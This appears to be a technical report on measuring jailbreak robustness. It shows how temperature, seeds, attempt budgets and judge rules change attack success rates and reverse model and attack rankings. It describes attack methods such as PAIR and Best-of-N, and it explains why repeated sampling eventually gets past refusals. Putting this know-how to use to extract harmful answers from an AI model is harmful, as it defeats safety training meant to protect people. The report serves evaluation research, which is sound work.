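# How sampling settings and random seeds affect jailbreak robustness rankings

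## How a jailbreak test produces a score

Language models are programs that continue text. Developers train chat assistants built from them to answer most requests and decline some, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. To measure how well a model resists jailbreaks, researchers send it a fixed set of harmful requests, often disguised or altered, and report the share that succeed, called the attack success rate (ASR).

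Researchers use the ASR to argue that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger. But the ASR also depends on how the test is run: how much randomness goes into the wording of the answer, how many tries each request gets, what instructions come before it, and who or what judges whether the answer is harmful. Some of these choices may only raise or lower all the scores, while others may change which model or attack ranks higher. Another concern is that some tests take a single, non-random answer to each request, but a real attacker can ask again. Following one request through a test from beginning to end makes these effects easier to see.

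### From the request to the prompt

The 100 harmful requests in the public benchmark *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) include one for a phishing email, a fraudulent message that tricks people into giving away their passwords.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack as a transformation that maps the original request to a new prompt. The transformation might wrap the request in a fictional scenario, translate it, or add a string of characters that a search program found by trial and error. It can also leave the request unchanged, which is the usual baseline. Some attackers develop the prompt on the model under test, while others develop it on a different model and then try it on the one under test, which researchers call a transfer attack.

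The evaluator then places the prompt in a conversation. Most chat models accept a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or operator that comes before the user's messages. It can tell the model to talk like a pirate or to refuse dangerous requests.

A chat template turns a conversation into the one long sequence of tokens that the model receives. These tokens are words, pieces of words and special markers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, compares two chat models that started from the same base model. One model's template puts a pair of instruction tags around each user message, while the other's puts a marker naming the speaker at the start of every message. Hugging Face warns that both models would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Many templates also end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and without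 it a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Two evaluators who type the same words can therefore test the model on different inputs if their templates differ.

### Drawing the response

Given the sequence so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the software picks one token and appends it, and the whole computation runs again for the next position. The temperature is a setting inside the softmax. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write it this way, with $u_l$ for the score of token $l$ and $t$ for the temperature:

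$$p(l) = \frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(u_{l'}/t)}$$

Suppose only three tokens can start the reply to the phishing request, with scores of 3, 2 and 0.

| Opening token | Score | Probability at $t = 1$ | Probability at $t = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 3 | 70.5% | 87.9% |
| "This" | 2 | 25.9% | 11.9% |
| "Sure" | 0 | 3.5% | 0.2% |

Halving the temperature lowers the chance that a reply opens with "Sure" from about 1 in 28 to 1 in 459, with no change to the model. A reply that opens with "Sure" is not necessarily a jailbreak, because a model can start to comply and then recover with a safe answer (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*). But each token affects the probabilities of all later tokens, so an unusual early draw can change the rest of the response.

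At a very high temperature, all tokens become equally likely. As *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) explains, zero temperature amounts to always taking the likeliest token, which is called greedy decoding. The formula would divide by zero at $t = 0$, so software treats that value as a special case. In the example, greedy decoding gives "Sorry" every time. Because it picks one token at a time, the response it builds may not be the likeliest as a whole. Finding the likeliest response would mean searching an enormous number of possible sequences.

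Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities sum to at least $p$, so it keeps fewer tokens when the model is more certain. With $p = 0.9$ at temperature 1, "Sorry" and "This" together reach 96.5%, so "Sure" drops out. Its probability at that step is then exactly zero, and repeated sampling can't produce it there. An evaluator who reports the temperature but not top-k and top-p omits settings that can matter a good deal for rare answers.

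The seed determines the random numbers used to draw tokens. It is the starting number for a generator that produces the same series every time it starts from the same seed. For example, the generator might return 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the three tokens laid along that scale in the order of the table. At temperature 1, "Sorry" and "This" cover the scale up to 0.965, so the draw produces "Sure". At temperature 0.5, they cover it up to 0.998, so the same number produces "This". Fixing the seed therefore fixes the random numbers, but the answers can still change if anything else does.

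A full description of the sampling requires several numbers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a temperature of 0.8, top-k of 40, top-p of 0.9, a seed of 0, a penalty for repeating words and a limit on how much text the model can consider for two open-weight chat models, Llama 2 and Vicuna.

### Judging the response

The next step is to decide whether the response counts as a success. Beyer and colleagues note that human labelling costs too much for most studies, so nearly everyone uses an automatic judge.

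The simplest is a rule that looks for stock phrases of refusal and records a success when it finds none. Other judges are classifiers that researchers have trained on labelled answers, or general-purpose language models with written grading instructions. StrongREJECT, a published set of such instructions, is a good example of how much goes into one verdict. The judge notes whether the response is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rates its specificity $s$ and its convincingness $c$ from 1 to 5. The score is

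$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

Nguyen and colleagues count a response as a successful jailbreak when $z$ exceeds 0.5. A response rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and counts as a success, but one rated 3 and 3 scores exactly 0.5 and does not.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), another widely used benchmark, counts a response as a success if the model carried out the harmful task or clearly tried to, so a malicious program full of bugs can count. This criterion is meant to separate a model's willingness from its competence, which is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how useful the answer would be to a criminal. Two benchmarks with different criteria can therefore disagree about a response without either judge having made a mistake.

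### Where chance enters

Chance can come in when the attacker builds the prompt, when the model writes its response, and when the judge labels it.

Many attacks are themselves random searches. In PAIR, a second language model writes a disguised version of the request, then revises it based on the response. Chao and colleagues run this attacker model at temperature 1, in 30 parallel streams of up to three rounds each. A run with a different seed will produce different prompts, even if the model under attack uses greedy decoding.

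The target model's temperature, top-k, top-p and seed control the randomness in its responses. If the judge is a language model that samples its verdicts, it can add more randomness to the score. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) give an example with ten responses, seven plainly harmful and three borderline cases that the judge labels harmful half the time. One pass of the judge might record ten successes and the next only seven, for scores of 100% and 70% on the same text. If the three borderline labels are independent, each of those extremes has a one in eight chance of occurring on any pass. A keyword rule always gives the same text the same label, though that label can be wrong.

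The word "seed" in a paper is ambiguous. An evaluator who reports results over five seeds may have built the attack five times, built it once and sampled five responses, or run the judge five times on one set of responses.

### From verdicts to a rate

Call the requests $q_1, \dots, q_n$. Write $y_{i,t}$ for the model's response on attempt $t$ at request $i$, and let $J(q_i, y_{i,t})$ equal 1 if the judge records a success and 0 if it does not. With a single attempt at each request,

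$$\text{ASR@1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(q_i, y_{i,1}).$$

With an attempt budget of $N$ responses for each request, the usual rule counts a request as soon as any one of them succeeds:

$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{1 \le t \le N} J(q_i, y_{i,t}).$$

ASR@N is a share of requests and not of responses, which is easy to forget. Here are four invented requests with three attempts each.

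| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same twelve responses give four different scores, depending on how successes are counted. ASR@1 is 50%, because two of the four prompts, C and D, succeed on the first attempt. ASR@3 is 75%, because three of the four succeed at least once in three attempts. Five of the twelve responses succeed, or 42%. Monteuuis and colleagues propose a stricter count that accepts a prompt only if every repetition succeeds, which gives 25%.

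Papers use different terms for these measures. Chouldechova and colleagues write "one-shot" and "Top-1 of K" for what this report calls ASR@1 and ASR@N, while other papers write ASR for either. The $N$ attempts may be the same prompt sent $N$ times or $N$ differently worded versions sent once each. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) distinguishes these cases by writing ASR@(N, M), where $N$ is the number of altered versions of a prompt and $M$ is the number of responses to each. In some studies, a separate scoring program first picks the most promising of the $N$ responses and the judge evaluates only that one, so a success among the rest isn't counted.

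For a fixed prompt and fixed settings, the per-request success probability, $p_i$, is the total probability of all responses that the judge would count as successes. With sampling, ASR@1 is a noisy estimate of the average $p_i$, while ASR@N also depends on how quickly repeated attempts raise small probabilities of success. Greedy decoding does not estimate $p_i$, because it produces only one particular response, which the judge scores as 0 or 1. A request with a $p_i$ of 5% and a request with a $p_i$ of zero can therefore both produce a refusal.

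### What a ranking compares

Researchers rank models, attacks and defences. Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences and ranked both sides by average ASR, where a low average is good for a model and a high average indicates a strong attack. Each average depends on what else is in the comparison, so adding an attack can change a model's rank even if the model itself stays the same.

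A defence might be a filter around the model or a change to the model's training. The natural comparison is between the same model with and without the defence. Mazeika and colleagues also class system prompts as a defence, so a system prompt can be the defence being tested in one study and part of the setup in another.

These comparisons mean little unless the two scores measure the same quantity. One attack's ASR@1 and another's ASR@N do not. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing them to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under the other.

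Even with matched budgets, changing a setting can affect the level of the scores, their order, or both. Suppose model A has an ASR of 30% and model B has an ASR of 20%, and the evaluator then raises the temperature. If the scores rise to 50% and 40%, B is still the safer model. If they rise to 35% and 45%, A is now safer, which is a ranking reversal. Let $D(s)$ be the ASR of A minus the ASR of B under settings $s$. The order reverses when $D$ changes sign between one choice of settings and another. This requires the change in settings to shift one model's score relative to the other's by more than the gap between them, so models with nearly equal scores swap places easily.

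Someone choosing between two models needs to know which one ranks higher. A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs the score itself, because all the models in a stable ranking could still score too low.

### Why evaluators favour greedy decoding

Beyer and colleagues describe greedy decoding as the dominant choice in jailbreak research. One reason is that it needs only one response per prompt. Testing ten attacks on ten models with 100 requests already takes 10,000 responses and as many verdicts, and sampling 100 responses to each prompt would raise both numbers to a million. Mazeika and colleagues say they adopted greedy decoding "to improve evaluation efficiency".

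The other reason is that anyone who repeats the test should get the same answers. Chao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for every model in their benchmark with this in mind. Reproducibility is a sensible aim for a public leaderboard, but a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical outputs in practice.

Chatbots usually sample their answers, so a greedy test examines the model under conditions its users rarely meet. Some commercial models no longer let evaluators choose the temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who requested a temperature of 0.1 got an error message stating that the model supports only the default value of 1. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature, top-p and top-k as settings that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 no longer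 supports and that have no effect if a request includes them. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 there without reading the guide will wrongly report that the test was greedy.

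## What probability theory predicts about repeated attempts

Someone who gets a refusal from a chatbot can send the same prompt again in a new conversation. If the chatbot samples its answers, the next one may be different. How much the extra attempts help depends on the probability that each one succeeds, and the number of attempts can change which of two models looks safer.

### One request

Take a single request with success probability $p$. Suppose that $p$ is the same on every attempt and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no effect on the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, two both fail with probability $(1-p)^2$, and all $N$ fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

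$$P(\text{success within } N \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a request with $p = 1\%$. After 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60%, although each attempt has only a 1% chance of working. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at the 299th. More generally, if $p$ is small, $1/p$ attempts give a chance of about 63%. If a request works once in 10,000 tries, most people typing by hand won't send it enough times to succeed, but someone with a script can.

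### A whole test set

A benchmark contains many requests, and each has its own $p_i$. The expected score is the average of the one-request formula over all $n$ of them:

$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right].$$

In an invented example, Model A always complies with 20% of the requests and never with the rest, while Model B complies with any given request 5% of the time.

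| Attempts per request | ASR of model A | ASR of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | 20% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 20% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 20% | 92.3% |

With one attempt, A looks four times as vulnerable as B. With five attempts, the order reverses, and with fifty, B fails on nearly everything while A's failure rate is unchanged. These are exact expected values, so the reversal is not due to noise. Which model is safer depends on how many attempts attackers make.

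It is tempting to skip the averaging and put a model's ASR@1 straight into the one-request formula. For model A this would predict a score above 99.9% at fifty attempts, when the true score is 20%. The shortcut is valid only if all requests are equally hard. Otherwise some of the extra attempts go to requests that have already succeeded, and others go to requests that have little or no chance. If $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$, the expected score always lies in the range

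$$\bar p \;\le\; \text{ASR@}N \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^N.$$

The lower limit applies when every $p_i$ is 0 or 1, as in model A, and the upper limit when all the $p_i$ are equal, as in model B. If the average $p_i$ is 5%, the success rate after fifty attempts can therefore be anywhere from 5% to 92%, so an evaluator can learn very little from ASR@1 about how well a model resists a persistent attacker.

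Some rankings cannot reverse in this way. If one model's $p_i$ is at least as high as the other's on every request, its score is at least as high for every $N$. The same is true if one model's probabilities are at least as high at every position when both models' lists are sorted from lowest to highest. Models A and B don't meet this condition, because A has the higher values at the top of the sorted list and B has the higher values everywhere else. As $N$ grows, each model's score approaches the share of requests with any chance of success, which is 20% for A and 100% for B.

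### Greedy decoding

Suppose for simplicity that the greedy response to a request succeeds whenever $p$ is above one half. A request with $p = 0.3$ then counts as a refusal, although ten sampled attempts have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Requests can also be counted as certain successes when they are not, since at $p = 0.7$ about 30% of sampled attempts fail.

A greedy score can therefore be above or below the average score from single samples. If every request in the test has $p = 0.3$, greedy decoding gives an ASR of 0% and single samples average 30%. If every request has $p = 0.7$, greedy decoding gives 100% and single samples average 70%. In a mixed test set, these overestimates and underestimates may cancel, so the greedy average would look accurate even though it is wrong about most individual requests.

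The errors can also change the order of models. Greedy decoding gives model A 20% and model B 0%, so B appears perfectly safe. Greedy scores can even reverse the single-attempt order. If one model has $p = 0.45$ on every request and another has $p = 0.55$ on a third of the requests and zero on the rest, single samples average 45% and 18%, but the greedy scores are 0% and 33%.

Real models don't follow the one-half rule exactly, because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which may not lead to the most likely verdict. A reply might open with "Sorry" 30% of the time and with each of seven other words 10% of the time, and all seven might lead to harmful answers. Greedy decoding picks "Sorry" and the judge records a refusal, although $p$ is 70%. This case is plausible because refusals tend to use a few stock phrases, while compliant answers can start in many ways.

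In the long run, repeated sampling of the same prompt should find at least as many successes as greedy decoding. Top-k and top-p never remove the most likely token, so sampling can still produce the greedy response. If a consistent judge counts that response as a success, the request's $p$ is above zero and repeated sampling will eventually succeed. This could take a very long time if no other response counted, because a particular 300-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 70% appears less than once in $10^{46}$ samples on average. In practice, repeated sampling succeeds because many other responses also count.

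Nguyen and colleagues consider deterministic decoding a useful control but object to basing a safety assessment on it alone, because it suppresses the variation that ordinary settings produce. The arithmetic supports their objection, since a greedy score fairly describes a model that always runs greedily but puts no upper limit on how many attacks might succeed under sampling.

### Why some requests take so long

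In model B, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks by 5% with every attempt, which is exponential decay. Measured curves often flatten much sooner. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of a Best-of-N attack, which sends many randomly altered copies of each request, on 159 HarmBench requests. For each request, the chance that all $N$ attempts fail fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all requests, that chance followed a power law for most models, shrinking roughly in proportion to $N^{-b}$ for some constant $b$.

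Requests with a very small success probability per attempt, $p$, determine how the share of failures falls over many attempts. After 1,000 attempts, a request with $p = 1\%$ has almost certainly succeeded, but one with $p = 0.001\%$ has a 99% chance of never having succeeded. The requests that still fail after $N$ attempts are roughly those with $p$ below $1/N$. If the share of requests with $p$ below $x$ is proportional to $x^b$, the share that still fail after $N$ attempts is proportional to $N^{-b}$.

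Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent $b$ appears if and only if the density of success probabilities behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero. The rest of the distribution does not affect the exponent.

One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law, and its ASR rose faster. The attack succeeded on every request within the sampling budget, so there was no group of hard-to-jailbreak requests to slow the rise.

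### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Measuring ASR@1,000 directly on 159 requests means generating and judging 159,000 responses for each combination of model and attack. An evaluator would rather collect 100 responses per request and use them to predict ASR@1,000.

The naive method estimates each $p_i$ as the observed share of successes and puts it into the formula. This works poorly when successes are rare. For example, a request with $p = 0.5\%$ has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts. The estimated chance of success is then zero for every $N$, even though the true chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 99%.

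For smaller budgets there is a better method. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, describe an unbiased estimator for a request with $s$ successes in $b$ responses:

$$1-\frac{\binom{b-s}{N}}{\binom{b}{N}}.$$

This estimator is the share of all possible groups of $N$ responses, out of the $b$ collected, that contain at least one success. With one success in ten responses, the estimated chance of success within five attempts is 50%, compared with 41% under the naive method. But the estimator needs at least $N$ responses per request, so 100 responses aren't enough to estimate ASR@1,000.

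Going further requires an assumption about the requests whose success probabilities are too small to measure. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a method called SABER, which assumes that the $p_i$ follow a Beta distribution. The Beta distributions are a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1, with density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$ and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A small $\alpha$ puts many of the probabilities close to 0, and a small $\beta$ puts many close to 1.

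The model has a simple consequence. The first attempt at a randomly chosen request fails with probability $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. If it does fail, the request is more likely to be a hard one, and the next attempt fails with the higher probability $(\beta+1)/(\alpha+\beta+1)$, and so on. Multiplying $N$ such terms gives the exact share of failures, which the gamma function $\Gamma$, an extension of the factorial, expresses compactly:

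$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The approximation on the right holds for large $N$. It is the power law again, with $\alpha$ as the exponent.

With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, for example, the first attempt fails with probability $4/4.4$, or 91%. After 100 failures, the next attempt fails with probability $104/104.4$, or 99.6%. The table compares this distribution with another that has the same mean but a smaller $\alpha$.

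| Attempts per request | ASR for Beta(0.4, 4) | ASR for Beta(0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 25% |
| 100 | 74% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 52% |

ASR therefore grows slowly with repeated attempts when $\alpha$ is small. Feng and colleagues write the opposite in a passage on how many attempts an attacker needs, but their formula clearly implies slow growth. Reaching an ASR of 95% takes about 6,600 attempts per request with Beta(0.4, 4) and about six trillion with Beta(0.1, 1).

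All these figures describe an attacker who wants an answer to one particular request. Feng and colleagues also consider an attacker who picks a harmful request at random for each attempt. This case fits someone who would accept any harmful answer, for example to embarrass a company. Only the average of $p$, written $\bar p$, then matters, and the chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-\bar p)^N$. If $p$ follows a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution, the average probability of at least one success in fifty attempts is 66% for a single request and 99% for random requests.

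### How well the predictions worked

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests. They used three attacks: random changes to letters and capitalization, a trained model that generates text to append to the request, and a reasoning model that rewrites the request. The targets were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, both at temperature 1 and without an extra system prompt. The judges were the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4.1-mini with written grading instructions.

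For each of the twelve combinations, the researchers sampled every request 10,000 times, which gave them a reliable value of ASR@1,000 to check predictions against. They then drew 100 of those outcomes per request at random, predicted ASR@1,000 from them alone, and repeated this five times.

To make a prediction, they fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the counts of successes. The fit takes into account that zero successes in 100 attempts can come from a small $p$ as well as from $p = 0$. The best version of the method then starts from the measured ASR@100 and uses $\alpha$ only for the remaining stretch:

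$$1-\text{ASR@}1000 \approx (1-\text{ASR@}100)\left(\frac{100}{1000}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

SABER's predictions missed the measured ASR@1,000 by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the naive method, which treats rare successes as impossible. For the random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench judge, the naive method predicted 77%, SABER predicted 89%, and the measured value was 93%. SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, by as much as six points, so it tended to understate the risk it is meant to warn of.

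In the same experiment, two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini switched rank as attempts increased, again with the HarmBench judge. The attack that appends generated text had the higher ASR@1, but the random text changes had overtaken it by $N = 15$. The fitted distributions explain the reversal: Beta(0.16, 0.44) for the appended text (mean 27%) and Beta(0.37, 2.14) for the random changes (mean 15%). The appended text works almost every time on some requests and almost never on many others, much like model A. The random changes rarely work on the first try but have some chance of working on nearly every request, like model B. The fitted curves cross at about ten attempts, and the measured scores at 1,000 attempts were 75% for the appended text and 93% for the random changes.

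An evaluator who compared these attacks using one attempt each would pick the wrong one for testing robustness to persistent attackers, for whom fifteen attempts is not many.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same $p$. Separate conversations with new random numbers nearly meet these conditions. If a thousand calls reuse one seed and repeat the same random draws, they count as only one attempt.

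Attacks that learn from earlier responses, such as PAIR, also break the assumption. Each revision of the prompt may raise $p$, so a constant $p$ estimated from the first round could understate the later risk. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their method. Conversely, if a provider notices a long run of refused requests and closes the account, $p$ drops to zero, and curves fitted to uninterrupted sampling do not account for this.

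The formula can overestimate the chance of at least one success when several attempts share the same altered prompt. Suppose that one alteration in ten gives a request a 50% chance of success and the other nine give it none, so the average chance is 5%. Ten attempts, each with a fresh alteration, succeed at least once 40% of the time, as the formula predicts. Ten attempts with a single alteration succeed at least once only 10% of the time, because nine times in ten that alteration has no chance of success.

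*Escaping Alignment* proves the general result that, for the same number of responses, sampling one altered prompt repeatedly is never better for the attacker than drawing a new alteration each time. The two are equal only if all alterations work equally well. Two papers that report results after 100 attempts may therefore differ because the attempts in one used 100 alterations and those in the other used ten.

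### When the Beta distribution does not fit

Feng and colleagues modelled success probabilities with a Beta distribution because it makes the mathematics easy, though nothing about language models requires it. They then tested how well it fitted. Nine of the twelve combinations passed their statistical test, one was marginal and two failed. They attributed the poor fits to borderline test results or to an excess of requests with success rates near 0 or 1. A pass is fairly weak evidence of a good fit, since 159 requests might be too few to reveal a moderate misfit. However, the predictions for the combinations that failed were about as good as those for the rest.

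A Beta distribution also has no place for requests that can never succeed. It gives every request some chance, however small, so it predicts that the ASR will eventually approach 100%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single Beta curve could not describe its data and added a separate group of requests with $p = 0$. Feng and colleagues propose the same extension. If a share $\pi$ of the requests is unbreakable, then

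$$\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\pi)\left(1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}\right),$$

and the score levels off at $1-\pi$. Model A is an extreme case with $\pi = 80\%$. Unfortunately, 100 failures in a row look the same whether $p$ is zero or one in a million, so the data that an evaluator can afford may say little about where the ceiling is.

The more attempts a prediction covers, the more it depends on requests of this kind. *Escaping Alignment* tested the Beta model up to 10,000 attempts, using two Qwen models, 400 harmful requests and random noise as the alteration. The Beta model was fitted on up to 100 alterations, and its predictions of the remaining share of failures were typically off by a factor of 1.7 for the smaller Qwen model and 1.9 for the larger. An alternative model, in which the logarithm of $p$ roughly follows a bell curve, was off by a factor of 1.2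 for both. For the smaller Qwen model, the two prediction methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and differed only after that.

The bell curve puts fewer requests at extremely small $p$ than a Beta distribution does. Under the bell curve, failures fall faster than any fixed power of $N$, and the exponent increases with $N$. In the experiment, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and it showed no sign of levelling off. When the exponent rises like this, an evaluator who fits a single exponent to a short stretch of the curve will underestimate the score at large $N$. SABER's predictions were usually too low, which is consistent with this, though other explanations are possible.

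Some curves bend even more sharply, and researchers disagree about the reason. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, prove that the share of failures behaves for large $N$ like

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \sim C\,N^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu N}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $\nu$ depends on how many requests are close to the safest possible, and $\mu$ depends on how safe those requests are. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest requests carry some risk, $\mu$ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. Halder and colleagues attribute the exponential decline in their experiments to strong attacks that leave no request close to perfectly safe.

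*Escaping Alignment* offers a more mundane explanation. Every benchmark is finite and has a hardest request. Once all the others have succeeded, the curve depends on that one request, and the chance that a single request keeps failing always falls exponentially with repeated attempts. If this is the cause, the bend should move to larger $N$ as the benchmark grows, and it did in the experiment comparing random subsets of different sizes. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers both cases, but it makes an exponential bend in a benchmark curve poor evidence that an attack has weakened a model on every possible request.

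Kazdan and colleagues also fit a Beta distribution, but because hard requests matter more to the prediction, their method keeps sending attempts to the requests with the fewest successes so far. An easy request will succeed within a few attempts whether its $p$ is 25% or 75%, so the difference matters little for ASR@1,000. They also warn that if the success probabilities in a benchmark don't follow a Beta distribution, the prediction may settle on a wrong value however much data the evaluator collects.

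For rankings, these models are safest for finding likely reversals within or slightly beyond the number of attempts measured. If two curves are predicted to cross at 150 attempts and the evaluator has 100, it makes sense to collect more responses. A predicted ranking at a million attempts depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero.

### When every attempt has to succeed

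Under the stricter count that Monteuuis and colleagues propose, all $k$ attempts have to succeed. If the attempts are independent, a request passes with probability $p^k$, so the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,k}.$$

If all $k$ attempts must succeed, the ASR falls as $k$ grows and approaches the share of requests with $p = 1$, where $p$ is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The ASR depends heavily on the success rule. If $p$ follows a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution across requests, the ASR is 9% for a single attempt, 29% if any of five attempts may succeed, and 0.2% if all five must.

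The scoring rule can also determine which model ranks as more vulnerable. Suppose model C has a 50% chance of complying with each request, while model D has a 90% chance of complying with 40% of the requests and never complies with the rest. With one attempt per request, C scores 50% and D scores 36%. If either of two attempts may succeed, C scores 75% and D scores 40%. If both must succeed, C scores 25% and D scores 32%, so D ranks as more vulnerable. Extra attempts under the "any success" rule reveal requests with small success probabilities, while the "all succeed" rule gives most weight to requests with success probabilities near 1.

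The meaning of $p$ depends on which step the evaluator repeats. If the model generates a new response each time, $p$ is the chance that a response succeeds. If only the judge is run again on the same response, $p$ is the chance that it labels that response harmful. In this second case, a deterministic judge makes $p$ either 0 or 1, so the score is the same for every $k$.

The "all succeed" rule is useful for testing whether a jailbreak works reliably. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that a reliable jailbreak is more dangerous than one that worked once by luck, which is true when the prompts are otherwise alike. But an attacker who needs only one harmful answer can ignore the refusals. Model B scores 0.25% when two attempts must both succeed, but it answers 92% of the requests at least once in fifty attempts.

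## Experiments that change only the temperature or the seed

An evaluator can measure how much sampling affects a score by rerunning a test with the same model, requests and judge, changing only the temperature or the seed. Several groups have done this, mostly with small open-weight models. Many individual verdicts changed between runs, but the overall score changed much less, and a higher temperature did not always raise it.

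### Twenty answers to each request

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for a total of 70,080 answers. Top-k and top-p were off, and there was no system prompt. The requests came undisguised from HarmBench and AdvBench, another public collection, so the study measures how consistently models refuse plain requests and doesn't test any attack. (An earlier version of the paper named a different dataset and gave slightly different figures.) Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

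The main measure is the Safety Stability Index (SSI), the share of a request's answers that carry its most common label:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max(n_{\text{refuse}},\, n_{\text{partial}},\, n_{\text{comply}})}{20}$$

One request for harmful instructions got 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 compliant ones, so its index is 9/20, or 0.45. A request scores 1 if all its answers have the same label, and otherwise counts as a flip.

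| Model | Mean SSI | Requests that flip | Answers that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 81.3% |

Between 18% and 28% of requests flipped, depending on the model. Some of these flips were between a refusal and a partial answer. The average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. The flip rate also depends on how many answers the evaluator collects. A request with a 5% success probability has a 10% chance of flipping across two answers and a 64% chance across twenty, so more seeds would have produced more flips from the same models.

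The index is the same for 19 refusals and one compliant answer as for 19 compliant answers and one refusal, so a high index doesn't mean that a model is safe. Gemma is the most stable model in the table but refuses least, while Qwen 3 refuses most and is tied for least stable.

The 20 answers mix four temperatures, so some requests may flip because the temperature changed and others because the seed did. Averaged over the models, 7.8% of requests flipped across the five seeds at temperature 0, and 19.4% did at temperature 1. Decoding at temperature 0 is greedy, so in principle it should produce no flips. The flips at that setting come partly from computations that don't repeat exactly and partly from a judge that sometimes gives identical answers different labels.

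### Why the average barely moves

Suppose that 88 of the 876 requests have a 50% probability of success and the rest have a probability of zero. Two runs with different seeds will disagree on about 44 requests. Roughly 22 go from refusal to success and 22 go the other way, so the changes nearly cancel. Each run gives an ASR of about 5%, with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. The verdict on request $i$ has a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)$, and it differs between two runs with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. If $F$ is the expected share of verdicts that change between two runs, and the draws for different requests are independent, the standard deviation of the ASR in one run is

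$$\sqrt{\frac{F}{2n}}.$$

With 876 requests, a run has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points even if a tenth of the verdicts change. Larsen warns that evaluators using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. That is a real danger for a developer checking whether a fix worked on one prompt, but much less of one for the average over a large benchmark.

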